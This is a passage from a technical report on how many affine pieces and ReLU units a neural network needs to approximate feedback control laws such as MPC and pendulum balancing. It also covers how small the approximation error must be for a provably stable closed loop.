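A curvature bound reduces the number of pieces needed only if the pieces can slope. *Adaptive and anisotropic piecewise polynomial approximation* proves that the error of a piecewise constant approximation on N equal cells cannot fall faster than 1/N, even for smoother functions, unless the function is constant. The construction behind the lattice theorem uses plateaus that nearly fill their cells, so it would gain almost nothing from a curvature bound.

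The error of approximating a curved law with p linear pieces also has a lower bound. A theorem in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that for every function of one variable that has three continuous derivatives and is not affine, the error is at least C/p², where C > 0 depends on the function. The triangle wave, by contrast, shows only that some law with slope K needs many pieces, and a straight line with the same slope needs one. The theorem goes back to *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation* (Sasao, Frenzen and Butler, 2010), which was motivated by circuits that compute arithmetic functions from straight segments.

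The proof is a sum over the pieces. If an affine function stays within ε of the law F on a cell, the line through the law's own end values stays within 2ε. On a narrow cell this line errs by about h²|F″|/8, so h√|F″| is at most about 4√ε. Adding this up over all p cells gives, for small ε,

p ≥ (1/(4√ε)) · ∫ √|F″(x)| dx.

The integral also determines where the pieces should go, since each should receive an equal share of it. *On the Algebraic Complexity of Optimal Polynomial Approximation Constants* (2026) works this out between 0 and 1 for √(1 + t²), which curves most at zero. With four pieces, the best breakpoints are at about 0.21, 0.44 and 0.69, compared with 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for equal cells.

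Similar bounds hold if one uses the average squared error instead of the largest error. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) derives them for quadratic functions and for functions whose curvature stays above a positive minimum.

### The pendulum's balancing torque, counted both ways

The torque that holds the pendulum still at angle a is u = −4.9 tan(a). Between −0.8 and 0.8 radians, it stays within the motor's limit of 6. At the ends of this range, its slope reaches 10.1 in magnitude and its second derivative 20.8. The permitted error here is 0.033, which is μ/3 for the last row of the pendulum table. All counts below are this report's own calculations.

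| Information used | Pieces |
|---|---|
| One slope bound for the whole range | 245 |
| A separate slope bound for each cell | about 154 |
| One curvature bound, interpolation on equal cells | 15 |
| One curvature bound, shifted lines on equal cells | 11 |
| The curve itself, cells of any width | 5 |

The minimum is five pieces. A continuous function with kinks at ±0.39 and ±0.62 stays within 0.031 of the curve, while no function with four pieces stays within 0.033, even if it is allowed to be discontinuous. The integral formula gives 5.07, which is slightly too high because the formula is exact only in the limit of small ε, and the curve is nearly straight around zero, where one piece can be 0.78 wide.

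Interpolation with 245 pieces would follow this curve to within about 0.0001, some 300 times more closely than required. The slope bound alone doesn't imply this, since a triangle wave with the same slope would need about 245 pieces. Local slope bounds don't help much either, because even the flattest part of the curve has a slope of 4.9, so almost all of the saving comes from the bound on curvature.

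### Curvature with several states

For n states, one can again interpolate on a grid of cubes, each cut into n! simplices. If the second derivative is at most M in every direction, the error is at most nMh²/8, and the count is about

n! · extentⁿ · (nM/(8ε))^(n/2)

With the curvature bound, the exponent of 1/ε is n/2 instead of n (own calculation). *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives a matching rate for ReLU networks built on such grids, whose mean-square error falls as N^(−2/n) with their size N. With six states, an extent of 1, K = M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the slope bound alone gives 7 × 10¹⁴ pieces on a simplicial grid, and the curvature bound gives 3 × 10⁸ (own calculation). Halving ε multiplies the first number by 64 and the second by about 8.

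No method can improve on the exponent n/2 when the control law is bowl-shaped, equal to (M/2) times the squared distance from the origin. Midway between two points a distance D apart, the bowl lies MD²/8 below the straight line joining its values at those points. If an affine function stays within ε of the bowl on a convex piece, this gap can be at most 2ε, so the piece can be no wider than 4√(ε/M). The number of pieces needed to fill the state set therefore grows as ε^(−n/2) (own proof).

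A law that curves in only one direction, such as the balancing torque on the pendulum's square of angles and velocities, needs only parallel strips, whose number grows as ε^(−1/2). For an arbitrary curved law of several variables, this weaker rate is the only lower bound one can guarantee. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) obtains its lower bound by restricting the function to lines along which it has non-zero curvature.

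The minimum number of pieces for a given law is difficult to compute once the law has two variables. According to *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions* (Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe, 2026), exact algorithms exist for one variable, but for two only in special cases such as the Euclidean norm. For other functions of two variables there were only heuristics, which produce a valid approximation without showing how far its number of pieces is from the minimum.

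Duguet and colleagues obtained the first lower bounds for the standard two-variable test problems. They select finitely many points of the domain and look for sets of points that no single affine piece can cover within the permitted error. For x² + 1/4 with an error of 1/4, for example, −1 and 1 form such a set, because an affine function within the permitted range at both points is at least 1 at zero, where the upper limit is 1/2. They then solve a colouring problem in which each colour stands for a piece and no such set may have only one colour. The smallest number of colours is a lower bound on the number of pieces. Together with better heuristics, these bounds settled 16 of the 45 test problems. The approximating function may jump between pieces, so a continuous network could need more of them.

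### How much of a published count comes from the proof

The grid of simplices also shows that the lattice theorem's count is far larger than the slope bound requires. If the cubes have side ε/K, every corner of a simplex is within ε/K of every point in it, so the interpolation error is at most ε. Ferlez and colleagues use cubes of half that side, which means four times as many cubes for two states, and count 20 pieces in each where interpolation needs two. Their count is therefore 40 times as large for the same approximation error. The factor is 328 for three states and about 168,000 for six (own calculation).

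For two states, all the counts are multiples of (K · extent/ε)². The last column gives their values for the pendulum's square with K = 4.9 and ε = 1/30 (own calculation).

| Method, two states | Multiple | Pieces for the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Plateaus and filled gaps (lattice theorem, 2020) | 80 | 6,914,880 |
| Interpolation as in the 2021 theorem | 18 | 1,562,912 |
| Interpolation on cubes of side ε/K | 2 | 172,872 |
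| The same with the sharpest error estimate | 0.65 | 56,448 |
| Lower bound for convex pieces | 0.06 | 5,476 |

The fourth row uses the fact that a point in a triangle cannot be far from all three corners. If the distances are weighted as in interpolation, the worst error is 4/7 · Kh, so the cubes can have side 1.75ε/K. The remaining gap to the lower bound is a factor of about ten. A better proof could therefore reduce the published count for this pendulum about a thousandfold, but every method that uses only the slope bound must allow for more than 5,000 pieces.

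The choice of simplices can change the exponent. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) takes one sample point at an arbitrary position in each small cube and joins the points into a Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of connecting scattered points. The proof uses a worst-case bound on the number of simplices, which is on the order of P^(n/2) for P points in n dimensions. Since P grows as (1/ε)ⁿ, the bound for six states grows as (1/ε)¹⁸, compared with (1/ε)⁶ for the number of simplices on a regular grid (own calculation).

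An interpolating function can be steeper than the law, and the drift bound of the 2021 theorem has to allow for this. *Some Essential Constructive Foundations for Systems and Control* (2026) avoids the problem by slightly shrinking and smoothing the law before interpolating it. If the grid is fine enough, the interpolating function then satisfies the same slope bound as the law, though smoothing uses up part of the permitted error.

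### The exponent n and the structure that weakens it

The exponent appears because a slope bound limits the law only near the points where its value is known. Each known value determines the command to within ε only up to a distance ε/K, and the number of such neighbourhoods that fit into the state set is proportional to (K/ε)ⁿ, a growth known as the curse of dimensionality. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) measures network size by a norm of the weights instead of a count, but for Lipschitz functions on a sphere the exponent still grows in proportion to the dimension.

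The curse of dimensionality applies to the whole class of laws with slope K, but a particular law may have structure that lets it use far fewer pieces. If a law depends on only k combinations of the n states, the number of pieces grows with exponent k instead of n. A linear law that saturates at two limits depends on a single combination, so it has three pieces whether the machine has two states or twelve. The states a machine visits may also lie near a curve or surface of low dimension, and then only the region around it needs fine pieces. A guarantee that relies on this must also show that disturbances and approximation errors never move the machine out of that region.

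Other laws are built from simpler functions. Suppose the command is a sum of six terms, each depending on one state and each approximated with 100 pieces. The sum can have 100⁶ = 10¹² pieces, since every combination of pieces can occur, but they all come from 6 × 99 = 594 kinks, and each kink needs only one ReLU unit (own example). This structure reduces the number of units but not the number of pieces. A lattice network would not benefit, because the number of distinct affine functions can also reach 10¹². In deeper compositions, the errors of the inner functions also add to the total error, multiplied by the slope of the outer functions.

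Saturation also reduces the number of pieces needed, because a single piece covers the whole region where the command sits at its limit, however large that region is. A steeper law has a thinner band in which the command passes from one limit to the other. If the pendulum's torque depended on the angle alone and had slope 60, it would go from −6 to 6 within 0.2 radians, a tenth of the state set. For a law with one such band, the number of fine cells grows as Kⁿ⁻¹ instead of Kⁿ (own calculation).

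The edges of the band are kinks, where no curvature bound holds. If the lines of a fixed grid miss a kink, the grid has to be finer there, as fine as the slope bound requires, but a network can place a boundary exactly on the kink. Linear MPC laws consist only of flat pieces and kinks, so the number of pieces can't be predicted from either smoothness constant. Li and You's double integrator example needs 115 pieces for zero error.

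## From affine pieces to layers and units

A network's memory and running time depend on its number of weights and units, which the number of pieces alone does not determine. Ten units in one layer can cut an interval into at most eleven pieces, but ten units arranged in five layers of two can cut it into 32. The deeper network does this by repeating a pattern, so a deep network can have very many pieces and still be unable to put them where a feedback law needs them.

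### Folding an interval

The tent map rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two units compute it:

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2).

A second layer of the same kind computes T(T(x)). T(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. The second layer therefore produces a full tent on each half of the interval, making a sawtooth with four straight runs. Each further layer doubles the number of runs. Ten layers have 20 units and make 1,024 runs, each with a slope of 1,024 up or down. A network with a single hidden layer needs 1,024 units to make the same sawtooth. Each unit adds at most one kink, so the 1,023 kinks take 1,023 units, and one more unit gives the first run the right slope.

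The triangle wave used to prove the minimum number of pieces for one state needs as many pieces as any control law with the same slope. A deep network can compute it with very few units, so a lower bound on the number of pieces is not a lower bound on the number of units.

The layers act like folds in a strip of paper. Changing one weight in the first layer changes all the pieces together, just as a single cut goes through every sheet. The ten-layer network has 61 weights and constants, but choosing 1,024 connected pieces freely means setting 1,023 kink positions and 1,025 heights, or 2,048 numbers in total (own calculation).

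Repetition helps when the law has a matching regularity. The parabola is an example, since on the unit interval

x² = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …,

where each further term applies T once more and divides by another 4. Stopping after ten tents gives exactly the interpolation of x² on 1,024 equal cells, with an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Thirty units are enough, because each layer needs two for the fold and one to carry the running sum. The number of pieces that a parabola needs grows as ε^(−1/2), but the number of units grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε.

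### The largest possible number of pieces

With n states, N units in one layer switch along N hyperplanes, which divide the state space into at most

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + …

pieces, where the sum runs over the ways of choosing up to n of the N units. Each later layer can divide every existing piece again, so the maximum for L equal layers is at most the L-th power of this sum. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, prove bounds of this kind for a wide range of networks. Depth can raise the maximum exponentially, while width raises it only polynomially.

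Karg and Lucia quote a lower bound on the maximum number of affine pieces, which comes from folding. With two states and ten units per layer, a layer can fold each axis into five segments, so that 25 regions of its input map onto the same output region. The maximum for five such layers is between 21.9 million and 551 million pieces, whereas one layer of fifty units makes at most 1,276 (own calculation, using the width in the last factor of the lower bound, where the printed formula has the number of layers).

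Karg and Lucia see this growth as the reason deep networks approximate complex functions better than shallow ones. Their own controller for the two masses on springs does not support that explanation. It has 36 units in six layers, and the MPC law has 2,317 regions, but a single layer of 36 units could already have as many as 66,712 pieces on four states (own calculation). The number of pieces therefore can't be what makes the deep network better. No network with only 247 weights and constants could place 2,317 arbitrary pieces. But the regions of an MPC law are not arbitrary, because they follow from a few matrices and limits, and a small error in a boundary between similar formulas hardly changes the command.

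### Exact representation

Every continuous piecewise affine function is a ReLU network. The lattice form of minima and maxima already proves this, and what remains is to count the units. Chen, Garudadri and Rao, in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022), do so for a function with q convex pieces and k distinct affine functions. Theirs is a lattice network with q minima, one per piece, over at most k functions each. The maximum of two numbers costs three units, one for the difference and two to pass on the other number, whose sign may be negative. The total is therefore roughly 3kq. With a and b as the base-2 logarithms of k and q, rounded up, the exact bound is

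units ≤ (3 · 2ᵃ + 2a − 3) · q + 3 · 2ᵇ − 2a − 3,

in at most a + b hidden layers. The number of states does not appear.

Since k is at most q, the bound is of order q² if one knows only the number of pieces. The bound is weaker if one knows only k, because the same affine functions can recur on many pieces. Each pair of these functions is equal along at most one hyperplane, so there are at most k(k − 1)/2 such hyperplanes, which limit q to the order of k²ⁿ. The bound on the number of units is then of order k²ⁿ⁺¹, or k · k! if that is smaller.

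Earlier proofs used log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, for every function of n variables. Chen and colleagues instead let the depth grow with the number of pieces, which saves many units. For five affine functions, their bound is 336 units with one variable (own calculation) and at most 3,615 with any number of variables, whereas a 2020 result by He and co-workers gives more than 10²⁸ even with one variable. For three affine functions of ten variables, the new bound is 95 units, compared with 8 × 10¹¹⁰ from a 2021 result by Hertrich and co-workers. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the network's weights. For each piece, it solves one linear program per affine function to decide whether that function belongs in the minimum.

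The new bound is still loose. For the saturated one-state law, it gives 44 units, although two are enough (own calculation). Chen and colleagues know of no tight bound for functions of more than one variable.

On a regular grid the number of units need only be proportional to the number of pieces (own calculation). The interpolation on triangles is a weighted sum of hat functions, each equal to 1 at its own grid point and 0 at all others. For grid side 1 and a grid point at the origin, the hat is

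max(0, 1 − max(0, x₁, x₂) + min(0, x₁, x₂)),

which takes seven units. The pendulum's 172,872 triangles then need about 610,000 units, whereas the general bound gives 1.4 × 10¹¹. For piecewise affine functions of two variables in general, Stargalla and colleagues cite a representation of linear size.

### Sizing a network from the MPC problem

For an MPC law, k and q normally come from the table of critical regions, which the network is supposed to replace. *AReN* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2019) gives an upper bound on the number of regions without computing them. Each critical region corresponds to a set of active inequalities, but most candidate sets never occur. AReN counts a set only if some single change to the planned commands would loosen all its inequalities at once. A set that contains both the upper and the lower limit of the same command fails this test. Because the test doesn't depend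 on the current state or the size of the limits, it is much easier than finding the regions, but it also lets through many sets that never occur.

A logic solver proposes the largest set of inequalities it can, and a linear program tests the set. If the set fails, the program identifies a conflicting group of inequalities, which the solver avoids from then on. If the set passes, AReN counts it and all its subsets.

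The printed proof relies on a false equivalence derived from a standard lemma on linear inequalities, but the count is still an upper bound (own proof). If some sequence of commands strictly satisfies every limit at a given state, then a step from the optimal sequence towards that sequence loosens every active inequality at once, so the active set passes the test.

For Li and You's double integrator, each of the ten planned commands can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or at neither, so the twenty input limits alone give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets (own calculation). That is far fewer than the roughly one million candidates but far more than the 115 actual regions. In tests on plants with 100 states, Ferlez and Shoukry counted more than 300,000 regions, about a tenth of the number of candidate sets, in under an hour and a half.

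AReN also needs the number of minima in the lattice, for which it uses the number of zones where the affine functions keep the same ranking. The printed formula for the number of zones is wrong because it counts one hyperplane per affine function, when there is one for each pair. For example, the graphs of four affine functions of one variable can cross at six points, which divide the input axis into seven zones, but the formula gives five. Even this underestimate exceeds 10³⁸⁹ for 300,000 functions and 100 state variables (own calculation).

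Using the region count for the number of minima as well fixes both problems (own remark). The lattice needs only one minimum per convex piece, and each counted set belongs to at most one critical region, which is convex. The case with 100 states then needs about 5 × 10¹¹ units, which is not astronomical but still too many for an onboard controller.

Karg and Lucia obtain an exact representation differently, by writing the law as the difference of two convex functions, each a maximum of affine functions. A chain of layers computes each maximum one affine function at a time. In every layer, n units pass on the state, and one more stores the largest value so far. A convex function with r pieces thus needs r layers of n + 1 units, and a law with m commands needs 2m such chains.

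With one state, the two convex functions together have only one more piece than the law, because one function takes the upward kinks and the other takes the downward ones. With several states, the split can require boundaries that the law does not have. Karg and Lucia state the network size in terms of the pieces after the split, so using their theorem requires computing the law and splitting it first.

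Karg and Lucia's example is an oscillator with two states and five critical regions, whose control law splits into two functions of three pieces each. Two networks, each with three layers of three units, have 18 units in total, compared with 150 from the bound of Chen and colleagues (own calculation). Karg and Lucia trained the networks on 1,000 sample points until the largest error fell below 0.001, rather than writing down the weights. The result is a good approximation at the size their theorem prescribes, although they call it exact.

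The number of units needed for the double integrator depends heavily on what is known about the control law. The first two rows of this table are this report's own calculations.

| Basis for the size | Pieces | Units |
|---|---|---|
| AReN's count for the input limits, one minimum per set | 59,049 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| The critical regions, with the bound of Chen and colleagues | 115 | 45,792 |
| Training, followed by a check with mixed-integer programs | not counted | 24 |

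The trained network is not exact, but its error is so small that exactness looks like an expensive requirement.

### Approximation with fewer units than grid cells

The modulus of continuity w(r) is the largest change in the command between two states at most r apart. For a law with slope bound K, it is at most Kr. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, show that, for any continuous law on the n-dimensional unit cube, some network of width of order N and depth of order L has an error of at most the order of

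√n · w((N² L² log N)^(−1/n)).

With a slope bound, an error of ε therefore requires N²L² log N to be of order (√n · K/ε)ⁿ. This is the number of cells in a fine grid, apart from factors that depend on n. The network has about N · L units, so the number of units grows roughly as the square root of the number of cells. For six states and K/ε = 100, a grid has 10¹² cells, and the network needs on the order of a million units, ignoring constants.

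The construction works like a look-up table. One part of the network computes a staircase function that maps the state to the index of its grid cell. It combines coarse and fine staircases like the digits of a number, which gives it far more steps than units. The other part maps the index to a command. Neighbouring cells have similar commands, so the network only needs to store whether the command goes up or down from one cell to the next, which takes about one bit. The construction packs many of these bits into the binary digits of a single weight, and successive layers extract them one at a time. The index is wrong in the narrow gaps between cells, where the staircase rises from one step to the next. The network therefore evaluates several slightly shifted copies of the function and takes medians to discard the wrong values.

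These networks do not have to be wide. *ReLU Network with Width d+O(1) Can Achieve Optimal Approximation Rate* proves that a width of n + 1 is enough to reach the optimal relation between error and number of weights.

### Why no network of that size can do better

The proof uses bumps, as Vozmishchev's count does. It divides the unit cube into m = Jⁿ cells, J along each side, and considers laws with slope K that have a bump of height K/(2J) in every cell, each pointing either up or down. A network whose error is smaller than the height of the bumps must have the same sign as the law at the centre of every cell. If networks of a given size could approximate all these laws that well, they could produce every pattern of signs at the m centres.

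The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of functions is the largest number of points at which the family can produce every pattern of signs. For ReLU networks with P weights and L layers, it is at most of order PL log P. A network of width N has about N²L weights, so m can be at most of order N²L² log(N²L). If J is larger than this allows, at least one of the laws has an error of K/(2J) or more. This lower bound on the error matches the rate the construction achieves, except that its logarithm also contains L. A different bound on the VC dimension, of order P times the number of units, removes the logarithm when the width is fixed. Shen, Yang and Zhang accordingly claim that the rate is optimal in width and in depth separately.

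The argument shows only that, for each network size, some law is this hard to approximate. Goebbels, in *On Sharpness of an Error Bound for Deep ReLU Network Approximation*, describes the result as showing that no smaller error bound holds in general for certain fixed widths and depths. A particular law, such as the parabola, can be much easier to approximate.

### What the saving in units costs

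Vozmishchev's count of laws shows that describing the hardest law takes on the order of (K/ε)ⁿ bits, which a network must store. The following table shows where a network with a million units would store 10¹² bits (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms).

| Width | Depth | Weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10¹² | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
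| 10 | 100,000 | 10⁷ | 100,000 |

The memory is the same in every row. A wide network needs fewer units but not fewer weights, and a deep one needs fewer weights only if each has more bits. Ordinary single-precision numbers have 24 significant bits, so they cannot store the weights in the rows with 100 bits or more. At 32 bits per weight, every network that handles the hardest law needs at least 3 × 10¹⁰ weights, whatever its shape. By the same argument, some law for the pendulum with K = 4.9 and ε = 1/30 needs at least 667 weights of 32 bits, because 21,316 bumps fit into the pendulum's square of states (own calculation).

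Training is unlikely to find such weights. If the weights have to vary continuously with the law, the error for laws with a slope bound can't fall faster than P^(−1/n), where P is the number of weights. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) describes this classical limit in a closely related setting. Shen, Yang and Zhang's rate at a fixed width is faster, P^(−2/n), so the weights must jump as the law changes, and two nearly identical laws can need entirely different networks. Training moves the weights in small steps, with little to guide it across such jumps. A staircase function is also flat almost everywhere, so on most of the state space a small change in its input does not change its output (own reasoning).

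The resulting network can also be very steep. A staircase that rises by 1 across a gap of width 10⁻⁴ has a slope of 10⁴ in that gap. The finished network stays within ε of the law, so the jumps in its command are small, but they can occur over tiny distances. This steepness would be harmless for the 2020 lattice theorem, but a slope of 10⁴ in the exponent of the 2021 drift bound would make the bound useless at any practical sampling period.

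### How many pieces networks have in practice

Folding multiplies pieces only if the layers also stretch. The tent map doubles all distances within each half of the interval, so its image can fill the whole interval again and meet every kink of the next layer twice. For networks with random weights, Goujon and colleagues bound the expected number of pieces per unit of length along a line through the input space. If each layer leaves distances unchanged on average, the bound is proportional to width times depth. If each layer stretches distances by a factor D greater than 1, the bound grows with depth L as Dᴸ. If each layer shrinks distances, extra depth soon adds almost nothing.

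That theorem applies to networks with independent random weights, such as those at the start of training. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) compares estimated piece counts, averaged over random seeds, with an upper bound.

| Layers | Units per layer | Estimated pieces | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 849 |
| 4 | 8 | 29 | 6.2 × 10⁵ |
| 2 | 128 | 4,399 | 6.6 × 10⁷ |
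| 3 | 128 | 6,136 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 128 | 7,063 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Going from two layers of 128 units to four layers of 128 units multiplies the upper bound on the number of affine pieces by 66 million and the estimated number by 1.6. The estimate is too low if it misses very small pieces, but the true number could be growing exponentially only if the estimate missed nearly all the pieces.

A controller trained to follow an MPC law is also unlikely to come near its maximum number of pieces. Li and You's network, with three layers of eight units, could have up to 50,653 pieces on two states by the product bound (own calculation), but the law it closely follows has only 115 regions. Reaching the maximum would require tens of thousands of kinks that the law does not have.

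## How small the approximation error must be for a stable closed loop

The size bounds in the previous sections take the permitted approximation error as given. The faster the original feedback law returns the state to its target, the larger this error can be without destabilising the closed loop. If the law only just stabilises the machine, it can tolerate almost no error.

### When the decrease outweighs the error

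Under the exact law, a Lyapunov function v decreases at every step. An error in the command shifts the next state, and v may be larger there than at the state the exact law would have reached. If this difference is smaller than the decrease under the exact law, v still decreases.

In the one-state example, the plant is x⁺ = x + u, the law is −x/2 for |x| ≤ 2, and v = x². If the network's command is off by e, the next state is x/2 + e, and

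v(x⁺) − v(x) = −¾x² + xe + e².

If the error is at most δ at every state, the right-hand side is negative whenever |x| > 2δ, so the state converges to the interval from −2δ to 2δ. The interval cannot be made smaller, because a constant error of 0.1 makes the state settle at 0.2.

Now suppose the error is at most c|x|, so that it shrinks as the state approaches the origin. The right-hand side is then at most (c² + c − ¾)x², which is negative for c < ½, and the state converges to the origin itself. At c = ½, the error can cancel the command and leave the state where it is.

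The same holds for any number of states. With a uniform error bound, the state converges to a small set around the target, and it converges to the target itself if the error is proportional to the distance from the target. Ordinary training is designed to make the error small everywhere but does not make it zero at the target, so proving convergence to the target takes extra work.

### A limit on the error and a limit on its slope

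In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, Fabiani and Goulart (2021) give one condition for each case. They use the optimal MPC cost as the Lyapunov function and treat the network's error as a disturbance on the exact closed loop.

The first condition limits the largest approximation error over all states. If this error stays below a threshold ζ, every trajectory that starts in a certain set stays within the state limits and converges exponentially to a smaller set around the origin. The second condition applies near the origin, where the MPC law is a linear feedback. If the Lipschitz constant of the error stays below a threshold ϑ there, the state converges to the origin. The two conditions can be combined only if the smaller set lies inside the region where the second condition holds.

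A Lipschitz constant L for the error gives the proportional bound ‖e(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ only if the error is zero at the origin. The printed lemma omits this requirement and is false without it (own remark). For example, a constant error of 0.1 has Lipschitz constant 0, yet the state in the one-state example settles at 0.2. Subtracting the network's command at the origin from its output makes the error zero there. This leaves the error's Lipschitz constant unchanged and at most doubles the largest error.

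Fabiani and Goulart tested six systems of two to four masses, joined to each other and to walls by springs and dampers, with commands limited to ±1. For each system, they trained a network of 41 to 73 units on 20,000 samples. They computed both quantities exactly with mixed-integer programs, which the next section explains.

| Case | Critical regions | Largest error | Threshold ζ | Slope of the error near the origin | Threshold ϑ |
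|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2,235 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| b | 9,161 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| c | not found within an hour | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| d | not found within an hour | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| e | not found within an hour | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| f | not found within an hour | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All six networks meet the first condition, but this is an easy test for these plants. In cases a and b, a controller that always outputs zero would also pass, because its error is at most 1 (own remark). This is plausible because the dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. The thresholds are also nearly as generous as possible. They depend on a parameter that trades the tolerated error against the guaranteed speed of convergence, and Fabiani and Goulart set it to 0.9999 out of 1, which leaves almost no guaranteed speed. The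 thresholds are also not proved, because ζ depends on the Lipschitz constant of the MPC cost, which was estimated numerically.

Cases c and f fail the second condition. In simulations from 1,000 starting states, the cost under these two networks was only about 10⁻⁵ higher than under MPC, in relative terms. The conditions are sufficient, so failing one of them does not show that a network is unstable.

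### Testing the decrease directly

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, argue that trained networks will often fail the slope condition. They tested networks of various sizes, trained on 1,000 samples, on a double integrator similar to Li and You's. To show convergence to a neighbourhood of the origin, the largest error had to be below 0.1673, and the larger networks met this limit. To show convergence to the origin itself, the largest error had to be below 0.0010 and the slope of the error below 0.0436. No network met the limit on the error, and the slopes were generally orders of magnitude too large.

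The failure on the first number probably has more to do with training than with the condition, since Li and You later trained a network to within 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ of its target on a closely related plant. The objection to the slope condition is more serious. Near the origin the law is linear, and a network may have a very thin affine piece there with the wrong gain. Such a piece hardly changes the command, but it counts in full towards the Lipschitz constant. A network with more units than it needs can form more of these pieces. Stability depends on the ratio of the error to the distance from the origin, which can be far smaller than the slope (own remark).

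Schwan and colleagues therefore check directly whether, from every state x in a given set, the network's command lowers the optimal MPC cost by at least a small multiple of ‖x‖² in one step. Computing the MPC cost is itself an optimisation, so the check has one optimisation inside another. They replace the inner one with its optimality conditions and obtain a mixed-integer program with a quadratic objective. The objective is a difference of two costs and therefore not convex, which makes the program harder to solve than the linear ones that Fabiani and Goulart use.

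A variant of the test fixes the first command to the network's, and MPC plans the remaining steps. If this plan costs less than the optimal plan plus the cost of the first step, then v decreases, because the rest of the plan, extended by one step of a linear controller, is a valid plan from the next state. This new plan omits the cost of the first step, and the standard design of MPC ensures that the added step does not raise the total.

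On the double integrator, the direct test proved convergence to the origin even for very small networks that did not meet Fabiani and Goulart's weaker condition. It could not prove convergence for some networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 units. Schwan and colleagues attributed these failures to chance in training.

Their second example is a power converter that sets a voltage by switching a current on and off. It has two states, and the command is the fraction of time that the switch is on, between 0 and 1. The network, which contains a small optimisation problem as its middle layer, gave commands that were off by as much as 0.24, but the direct test still proved stability. An error that large can be harmless if it occurs where the exact law produces much more decrease than stability requires, and a limit on the largest error can't take this into account. The controller ran on an inexpensive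 microcontroller, which needed at most 27.5 microseconds per command.

The direct test shows that v decreases on a set of states, but trajectories may leave that set. Stability therefore follows only on a level set of v (the states where v is below some value) that fits inside it. Schwan and colleagues used a Lipschitz constant of the network to find such a level set for the converter, and they call the resulting region very conservative. The proof also requires the network's command at the origin to be exactly zero. An offset of 10⁻³ raises v at the origin by an amount on the order of 10⁻⁶, an increase that a solver with finite precision can easily miss (own remark).

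They also tried starting with a robust controller. Tube MPC plans with tightened limits so that the state stays within a tube around the plan despite disturbances of a known size. For the converter, they designed the tube controller to withstand command errors of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to approximate it. A mixed-integer linear program showed that the network's largest error was 0.073, which is below 0.1, so the guarantee also holds for the network on every state where the tube controller has a valid plan. Once the state reaches a small set around the target, a linear controller takes over and brings it to the target exactly, so the network's error does not have to vanish at the origin. A later section replaces the mixed-integer program in this scheme with samples and a Lipschitz constant.

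### A guaranteed set proportional to the error

The earlier analysis of a uniform error uses L_v, the Lipschitz constant of v. A command error of δ shifts the next state by at most ‖B‖δ and so raises v by at most L_v‖B‖δ. This bound overstates the increase in v near the origin, where v is nearly flat. In the one-state example, v = x² has Lipschitz constant 4 on |x| ≤ 2, which guarantees only that |x| ends up below √(16δ/3). For δ = 0.001 this is 0.073, but the correct value is 0.002 (own calculation).

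For small errors, the width of the set should be proportional to the error, so the square root cannot be right. Near the origin the closed loop is linear, so dividing the state, the command and the error by ten gives the same motion at a tenth of the scale.

Li and You obtain this by proving that the MPC cost satisfies

|v(x) − v(y)| ≤ c₀ · max(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · ‖x − y‖.

The MPC cost v is a sum of squares of predicted states and commands, each of which is a Lipschitz function of the current state and zero at the origin. If a and b are the values of one of these functions at x and y, then a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). The difference a − b is at most proportional to ‖x − y‖, and the sum a + b is at most proportional to the larger of ‖x‖ and ‖y‖. The slope of v is therefore at most proportional to the distance from the origin.

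If v decreases by at least c₃‖x‖² per step under the exact law, then under the network

v(x⁺) ≤ v(x) − c₃‖x‖² + c₄‖x‖δ + c₅δ².

This has the same form as the one-state example, where c₃ = ¾ and c₄ = c₅ = 1. The state converges to the set where v ≤ c₆δ². Since v grows with the square of the distance, the width of this set is proportional to δ.

For their double integrator, Li and You find c₆ = 765,200. They calculated c₄ and c₅ region by region from the explicit law; the general formulas would have made c₆ nineteen times as large. The older argument gives the set v ≤ 4,832δ (own calculation). The two sets are the same size at δ = 0.0063, and the new bound is better only for errors smaller than that. The older bound also guarantees that the state stays in the starting set for errors up to 0.038, compared with 0.016 for the new one (own calculation). The older argument is therefore the better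 choice here for a designer who only needs the state to stay within limits.

### Tightened limits and the size of the network

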